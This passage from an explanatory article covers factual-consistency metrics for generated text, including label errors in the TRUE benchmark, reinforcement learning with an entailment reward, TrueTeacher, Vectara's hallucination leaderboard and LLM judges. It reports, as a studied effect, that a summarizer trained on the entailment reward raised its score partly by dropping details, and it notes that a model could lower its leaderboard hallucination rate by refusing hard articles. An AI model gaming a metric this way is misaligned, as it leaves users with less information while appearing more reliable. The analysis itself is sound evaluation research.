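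Honovich and colleagues suggested taking the lowest score instead of the average. SummaC's example would then score 0.04. But a single bad question would be enough to reject a good response, and Q² generates bad questions fairly often. End-to-end NLI has no averaging step and should detect any false detail, but it misses some too. The later metrics that Godbole and Jia tested still caught only about half of the unsupported claims in summaries and long answers that copied heavily from the source.

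### Errors in the labels

TRUE's labels are wrong most often on the examples that look hardest for the metrics. Honovich and colleagues read 80 examples that all three leading metrics had misclassified and concluded that 35 were mislabeled. They found 27 wrong labels among 100 examples that one or two of these metrics had misclassified, compared with 10 in a random sample of 100.

Even a 10% error rate in the labels lowers the best possible AUC. If 10% of the texts under each label belong under the other, a perfect metric would still give every truly consistent text a 1 and every other text a 0. AUC is based on pairs of texts, one labelled consistent and one labelled inconsistent. In 81% of pairs, both labels are right and the metric orders the texts correctly. In 18%, one label is wrong, so the texts tie, which counts as half. In the remaining 1%, both labels are wrong, so the metric's order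 is counted as wrong. Its AUC is 0.81 + 0.09, or 90 on TRUE's scale. The leading metrics' scores of about 81 look better against 90 than against 100.

Szpektor returned to the question with a group from the Technion in Israel. For *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024, revised 2025), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues drew 160 examples from each of four TRUE datasets. They had GPT-4 and PaLM2, two large language models from 2023, judge each example under four differently worded prompts, then averaged the probabilities. Where the resulting label differed from the original, two of the researchers judged the example without seeing either label, then discussed their disagreements.

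| Dataset | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MNBM | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS | 22.5% | 6.2% |

Some labels are plainly wrong. One summary of a BBC article about a 15-year-old who drove a tractor as a taxi for his drunk friends had him "driving a taxi on a night taxi", yet it was labelled "consistent". Other errors may come from TRUE's conversion of the labels rather than careless annotators, particularly in BEGIN, where generic replies became "inconsistent". The two authors sided with the models in a little under half of all the disagreements, and in over two-thirds of those where the models' confidence exceeded 95%.

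BEGIN's error rate also casts doubt on BERTScore's win there. If 21.2% of all BEGIN's labels are wrong, a perfect metric could score at most about 84, even with the most favourable distribution of errors. BERTScore scored 87.9, so part of its score may come from agreeing with wrong labels.

The corrections changed the ranking of the nine models in the study. GPT-4's AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.93, which moved it from third place to first. A fine-tuned NLI model fell from 0.93 to 0.91 and lost first place. A second fine-tuned model dropped from second place to eighth. Both had been trained on other examples from the same four datasets, with the original labels, and Nahum and colleagues suggest that they had learned the annotators' mistakes. Where the old and corrected labels differed, 58% of the examples were in fact consistent, but the second model classified only 36% of them as consistent.

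However, the design favoured the large language models. The authors reconsidered a label only if GPT-4 and PaLM2 together had disagreed with it. On BEGIN, the pair's answers initially matched 65.6% of the labels, and that figure could only rise, as it did each time the authors sided with the pair. If the pair and the original annotators made the same mistake, it stayed in the data and counted as a correct answer. The rise in GPT-4's score therefore reflects both the correction of bad labels and the way the examples were selected. Llama 3 and Mistral, which had no part in choosing the examples, gained 0.09 to 0.11, but they may share many of GPT-4's judgements. The label error rates are biased downward because they leave out every mistake the pair did not notice.

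A separate recheck, *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025), avoided part of this problem by leaving the four language models it used to flag doubtful labels out of its later comparison. Those models checked 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets. People then read the 344 most suspicious cases and found that 6.7% of all the examples had wrong labels. After the researchers cleaned the data, MiniCheck, a small specialised model, fell from second place to fifth among nine.

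They put another 9.1% of the examples in a separate class because neither label was clearly right. The label for one example depended on whether the reader knew that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. TRUE has no such class, and the people who labelled its datasets sometimes disagreed about the same text. When Tang and colleagues merged nine collections of labelled summaries, they found 100 summaries that appeared twice with opposite labels. Of these, 98 appeared in both FRANK and the collection that TRUE calls MNBM.

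## How has the work changed model training and hallucination evaluation?

About a year after TRUE, Google researchers including Szpektor and Aharoni used its entailment model to train a summarizer. Their paper, *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023), used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its outputs earn a higher score, called the reward.

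They worked mainly with XSum. A summarizer normally learns by imitating the human-written summaries in its dataset, but when people rated 100 of those in XSum, they chose "fully supported" in only 23.6% of the ratings. The new reward is therefore based on comparing the model's output with the article rather than with the human-written summary.

### A metric as a reward

The model starts as an ordinary summarizer and then writes new summaries one token at a time. Each token earns a reward:

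reward = (1 − α) × log P(entailment) + α × log(p₀ / p)

P(entailment) is the probability that the article entails the finished summary, according to TRUE's NLI model. This term is 0 before the last token, because the NLI model needs a complete text. In the second term, p is the probability that the model in training gives the token, and p₀ is the probability that the original summarizer gives it. This term penalizes drift from the original summarizer, so that the model keeps producing useful summaries. A smaller α puts more weight on consistency.

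With α at 0.1, raising the probability of entailment from 0.1 to 0.9 adds 0.9 × (log 0.9 − log 0.1), or about 1.98, to the total. Each token to which the new model assigns four times the original model's probability subtracts 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14. About 14 such tokens would cancel the gain, so a small correction scores higher than a complete rewrite.

Roit and colleagues used this setting for their most consistent model, which had 11 billion parameters:

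| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that pass the NLI model | 63.9% | 94.7% |
| Q² score | 41.1 | 54.8 |
| Human ratings of "fully supported" | 27.3% | 56.6% |
| ROUGE with single words | 45.3 | 41.8 |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 17.7 |

The first row is weak evidence, since training directly optimised that number. The human ratings are much stronger evidence. Three people rated each of 100 summaries, and the share of favourable ratings doubled. The raters also found the new summaries better at covering the main point (78.0% against 61.6%). A simpler use of the same NLI model, removing unsupported summaries from the training data, raised the share of favourable ratings only to 31.3%, an increase within the margin of error.

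The NLI model's acceptance rate was 37 percentage points higher than the raters' before training and 38 points higher after. Part of the difference comes from the instructions, which told raters to reject a summary for any slight deviation. But the NLI model also missed real errors. Of the 39 summaries that most raters rejected, 28 added a small detail such as a name, a number or a job title. One article mentioned a Kevin O'Malley without saying what he did, and the summary called him the Irish ambassador. The NLI model had accepted most of these summaries, perhaps because it drew on world knowledge as well as the article. Once the NLI model accepted nearly every summary, the reward could do little to correct the errors that remained.

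The summarizer also became more consistent by leaving out details. In a version with α at 0.2, the researchers studied 60 summaries whose NLI verdict changed during training, mostly from fail to pass. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail. For example, it dropped "on suspicion of manslaughter" from a summary about two people arrested after a boy's death at a water park. The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, cut its summaries to half the length of the human-written ones, while the two larger models changed their average length only slightly.

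Q² would have been much slower to compute as a reward, but in principle it could penalize the specific phrase that failed. The NLI reward is a single score for the whole summary, so the training algorithm has to infer which words caused a low score.

### A benchmark as a target

TRUE also gave researchers a score to improve on. In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023), again including Szpektor and Aharoni, tried to improve the NLI model itself by training it on articles and summaries. Earlier researchers had made such training data by altering human-written summaries, for example by swapping names. These changes produce only the kinds of error that the researchers thought of, and sometimes no error at all.

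TrueTeacher collects real mistakes instead:

1. Train five summarizers of different sizes on XSum.
2. Have each one summarize the same CNN and Daily Mail articles.
3. Ask FLAN-PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, to label each summary as consistent or inconsistent.
4. Train an 11-billion-parameter model on these labels, together with ANLI, the data behind TRUE's NLI model.

Summarizers of different sizes produced a range of errors. FLAN-PaLM labelled 68% of the smallest summarizer's output factually inconsistent, compared with 14% of the largest's. It labelled about 1.4 million summaries in total.

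On TRUE's five summarization datasets, the extra data raised the smaller model's average AUC from 82.7 to 87.8. It outperformed FLAN-PaLM, which had labelled its training data and scored 84.9. Gekhman and colleagues attribute this to specialization, since the smaller model had learned one task from over a million examples of relevant text.

The TrueTeacher paper also compared its data with Falsesum, a method that inserts wrong phrases into human-written summaries, using 100,000 examples from each. When combined with ANLI, the two sets did equally well on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the source of both, with AUCs of 87.9 for TrueTeacher and 87.8 for Falsesum. On summaries of BBC articles, the model scored 85.0 with ANLI alone. Adding TrueTeacher data raised this to 86.0, while adding Falsesum's artificial errors lowered it to 75.4, making the model worse at judging summaries of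 articles from an unfamiliar source.

TrueTeacher's advantage has not carried over well to summaries by large language models. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, measured its balanced accuracy at 77.6% on summaries from older systems of the kind found in TRUE, 61.6% on summaries by models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, and 57.4% on summaries of meetings. GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, scored between 80% and 85% on all three sets, so the newer summaries were not simply harder for every detector. Balanced accuracy, unlike AUC, depends on a classification threshold, and a badly chosen one may explain part of TrueTeacher's drop. Still, a high score on TRUE is a poor predictor of how well a detector will handle newer text.

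### A released model and a public leaderboard

In December 2022, Google released an entailment model, *t5_xxl_true_nli_mixture*, for others to use. It has the same size and design as the model in TRUE but different training data. Google lists six training datasets for it, which do not include ANLI. Three of the six, FEVER, VitaminC and PAWS, also supply test data for TRUE. The paper's average of 81.5 therefore does not apply to the released model, and testing the model on those three datasets would overstate its performance.

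Researchers outside Google have used the work to find difficult cases. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) ran five detectors, including TrueTeacher and an entailment model credited to the TRUE paper, on summaries by ten large language models. They kept the articles on which the detectors disagreed most and had experts label 660 summaries. The entailment model had a balanced accuracy of 50.6% on these summaries, and TrueTeacher had 54.2%. The best detector, GPT-4 Turbo, reached only 57.7%. Because the cases were chosen for their difficulty, these figures are weak evidence of how the detectors perform on ordinary summaries.

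Bao and colleagues also used a separate label, "benign", for true or reasonable additions that the article did not support. In 21% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries, the annotators found benign additions and nothing worse. TRUE's strict rule rejects all of these summaries. It would rarely have rejected a true addition in the 2020 data from Maynez and colleagues, so the choice of definition seems to matter more for newer models.

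Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, used TRUE to promote its own detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM). Vectara's *Cut the Bull... Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, from 2023, gives the company's own results on nine of TRUE's 11 datasets. HHEM had an AUC of 87.2 and TrueTeacher 86.4. On the five summarization datasets, TrueTeacher scored higher, with 86.8 to HHEM's 85.0. Both gaps are small compared with how much results for the same detector differ between teams. For example, Vectara reported 75.1 for the simpler version of SummaC on the summarization datasets, while TRUE reported 80.2.

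The company then built a public leaderboard on HHEM. Each language model summarizes the same articles, HHEM gives every summary a score from 0 to 1, and a summary below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The first version used about 1,000 articles. One said police had found "plants" in "an elaborate grow house", but Google's PaLM described them as "cannabis plants worth an estimated £100,000". GPT-4 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.0%, and the chat version of PaLM had the highest, at 27.2%.

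By late 2025 the best models' scores were close together, so Vectara replaced the articles. The new set has over 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. Hallucination rates rose sharply. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate at launch, 3.3%, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both exceeded 10%. According to DEV.co's *hallucination leaderboard*, a third-party guide, the leaderboard was last updated in May 2026 and uses HHEM-2.3 as its detector. The articles are not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

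When hallucinations are rare, even a good detector distorts the measured hallucination rates. Suppose it catches 80% of summaries that contain hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. A model that hallucinates in 4% of its summaries would get a measured rate of 8.0%, and a model that hallucinates half as often would get 6.5%. The models are ranked correctly, but most of the flagged summaries are false alarms, and the difference between the models looks much smaller than it is.

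The order seems fairly reliable when models differ widely. Human labels showed clear and unwanted hallucinations in 39% to 74% of the summaries from each of the ten models in FaithBench. The models' ranking by this measure has a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with their ranking on Vectara's leaderboard at the time. Yet on the same summaries, the versions of HHEM that Bao and colleagues tested had balanced accuracies of only 49% to 56%. As in the Q² experiments, a metric can rank systems well while often misjudging single texts. Models with similar hallucination rates are harder to rank, and those are the comparisons that matter at the top of a leaderboard.

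Vectara's rates also measure something different from the "hallucination rate" in AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis that gives the model no source. Of the questions the model could not answer correctly, the AA-Omniscience rate is the share on which it guessed instead of declining.

### Judges and lists of claims

By 2025 many evaluators were prompting a large language model to judge whether a generated text was consistent with its source. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom worked at Vectara, compared these LLM judges with specialized detectors on four datasets, including FaithBench. GPT-4o had the best average balanced accuracy, 77.4%. A version of MiniCheck with 7 billion parameters reached 73.5%, an open version of HHEM 65.8% and TrueTeacher 62.5%. GPT-4o, HHEM and TrueTeacher had been used to select FaithBench's difficult cases, which probably lowered their averages.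 GPT-4o is now an old model and newer judges may well do better, but its verdicts were wrong often enough to need checking.

Examples labelled by people can make a judge much more accurate. In a method called FaithJudge, the judge first receives other summaries of the same article with the errors marked. On FaithBench, this raised the balanced accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini to 84.0%, from 68.8% with the best ordinary prompt. The judge detected 322 of 396 unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 consistent summaries. People have to annotate several summaries of every article first, which is practical for a leaderboard with a fixed set of articles but not for checking answers to new questions.

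In a second common method, a language model splits the text into short statements, and a judge or an NLI model decides whether the source supports each one. The score is the share of supported statements. The method resembles Q² but uses statements instead of questions, and it also shows which parts of the text the source doesn't support.

The evidence on whether splitting text into claims helps is mixed. In tests by Tamber and colleagues, GPT-4o averaged 73.0% when it checked lists of claims and 77.4% when it judged whole summaries with the best prompt. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Can We Trust the Judges?*. They took 100 correct answers to search questions and made four increasingly wrong versions of each. In an answer about Independence Day, the date of the Declaration changed from July 4 to August 5, then the year changed, and the last version said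 the colonies had broken free of Spanish rule. A good metric should score each version lower than the one before.

Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, was used in two ways. When it judged the answers itself, its scores had a Kendall correlation of −0.86 with the level of error, where −1 is perfect. When it only split the answers into claims for an NLI model to check, the correlation was −0.94. The other judges, all open models with 4 to 24 billion parameters, did worse than Llama.

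The two results are compatible because the tests measured different things. Tamber and colleagues wanted a yes-or-no judgment, and one error is enough for a no. Gharsallah and colleagues wanted to know how much of an answer was wrong, which the share of supported claims measures almost by definition. They also used metrics that compared each answer with a known correct answer instead of a source document, and tested none of the strongest commercial models as judges. Their results do not show that claim lists are better for deciding whether to accept a text.

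Small NLI models are still used, sometimes with little checking. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had three language models write 1,800 summaries of clinical trials and scored every sentence with a small NLI model. One person rated 51 of the summaries by hand. The NLI scores had a correlation of 0.30 with the overall ratings and almost none (−0.06) with the ratings for unsupported claims, the most common fault.

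Williams argues that a plausible invented claim can get a high entailment score because it does not contradict the trial record. But a sound NLI model should label such a claim neutral, so the problem may be this small model rather than entailment as a method. With 51 outputs, the 95% confidence interval for the overall correlation runs from 0.03 to 0.53. The study is weak evidence against larger models such as TRUE's, but it shows why researchers should check a metric against human ratings on the kind of text it will score.

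### What a text leaves out

All these methods check what a text states, so a model can score well by stating very little. The score of the summarizer that dropped "on suspicion of manslaughter" benefited from this. Measuring omissions requires a list of everything the text should have mentioned, which ordinary articles do not include.

*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) uses Formula 1 racing, where timing data record every pit stop, tyre change and finishing position, so a program can list the facts that an explanation of a team's strategy should include. Precision is the share of the model's claims that the data support, and recall is the share of the relevant facts that the model states correctly. The study combines them into an F1 score, as ROUGE does with words.

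Three of the six models show the effect in Portuguese:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Grok narrowly had the highest precision of the six models but the lowest F1. Claude stated nearly twice as many of the relevant facts, which gave it the highest F1 even though its precision was the lowest. Ranking the models by precision alone would put Claude last, although it was the most informative.

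The size of the effect depends on the language. Grok's brevity in Portuguese did not carry over to English, where its recall was 0.84 and its F1 was the highest of the six models. Asking for more detail did not reliably help. When Santillana told five of the models to state every fact the data supported, their average recall in English fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two improved.

Most users have no complete list of facts to check a summary against. Vectara's leaderboard partly addresses this by publishing each model's average summary length and the share of articles it agreed to summarize. Refusals do not count towards the hallucination rate, so a model could lower its rate by declining the hardest articles, but its published answer rate would also drop. Length is a cruder guide, because a longer summary does not necessarily include more of the important information.
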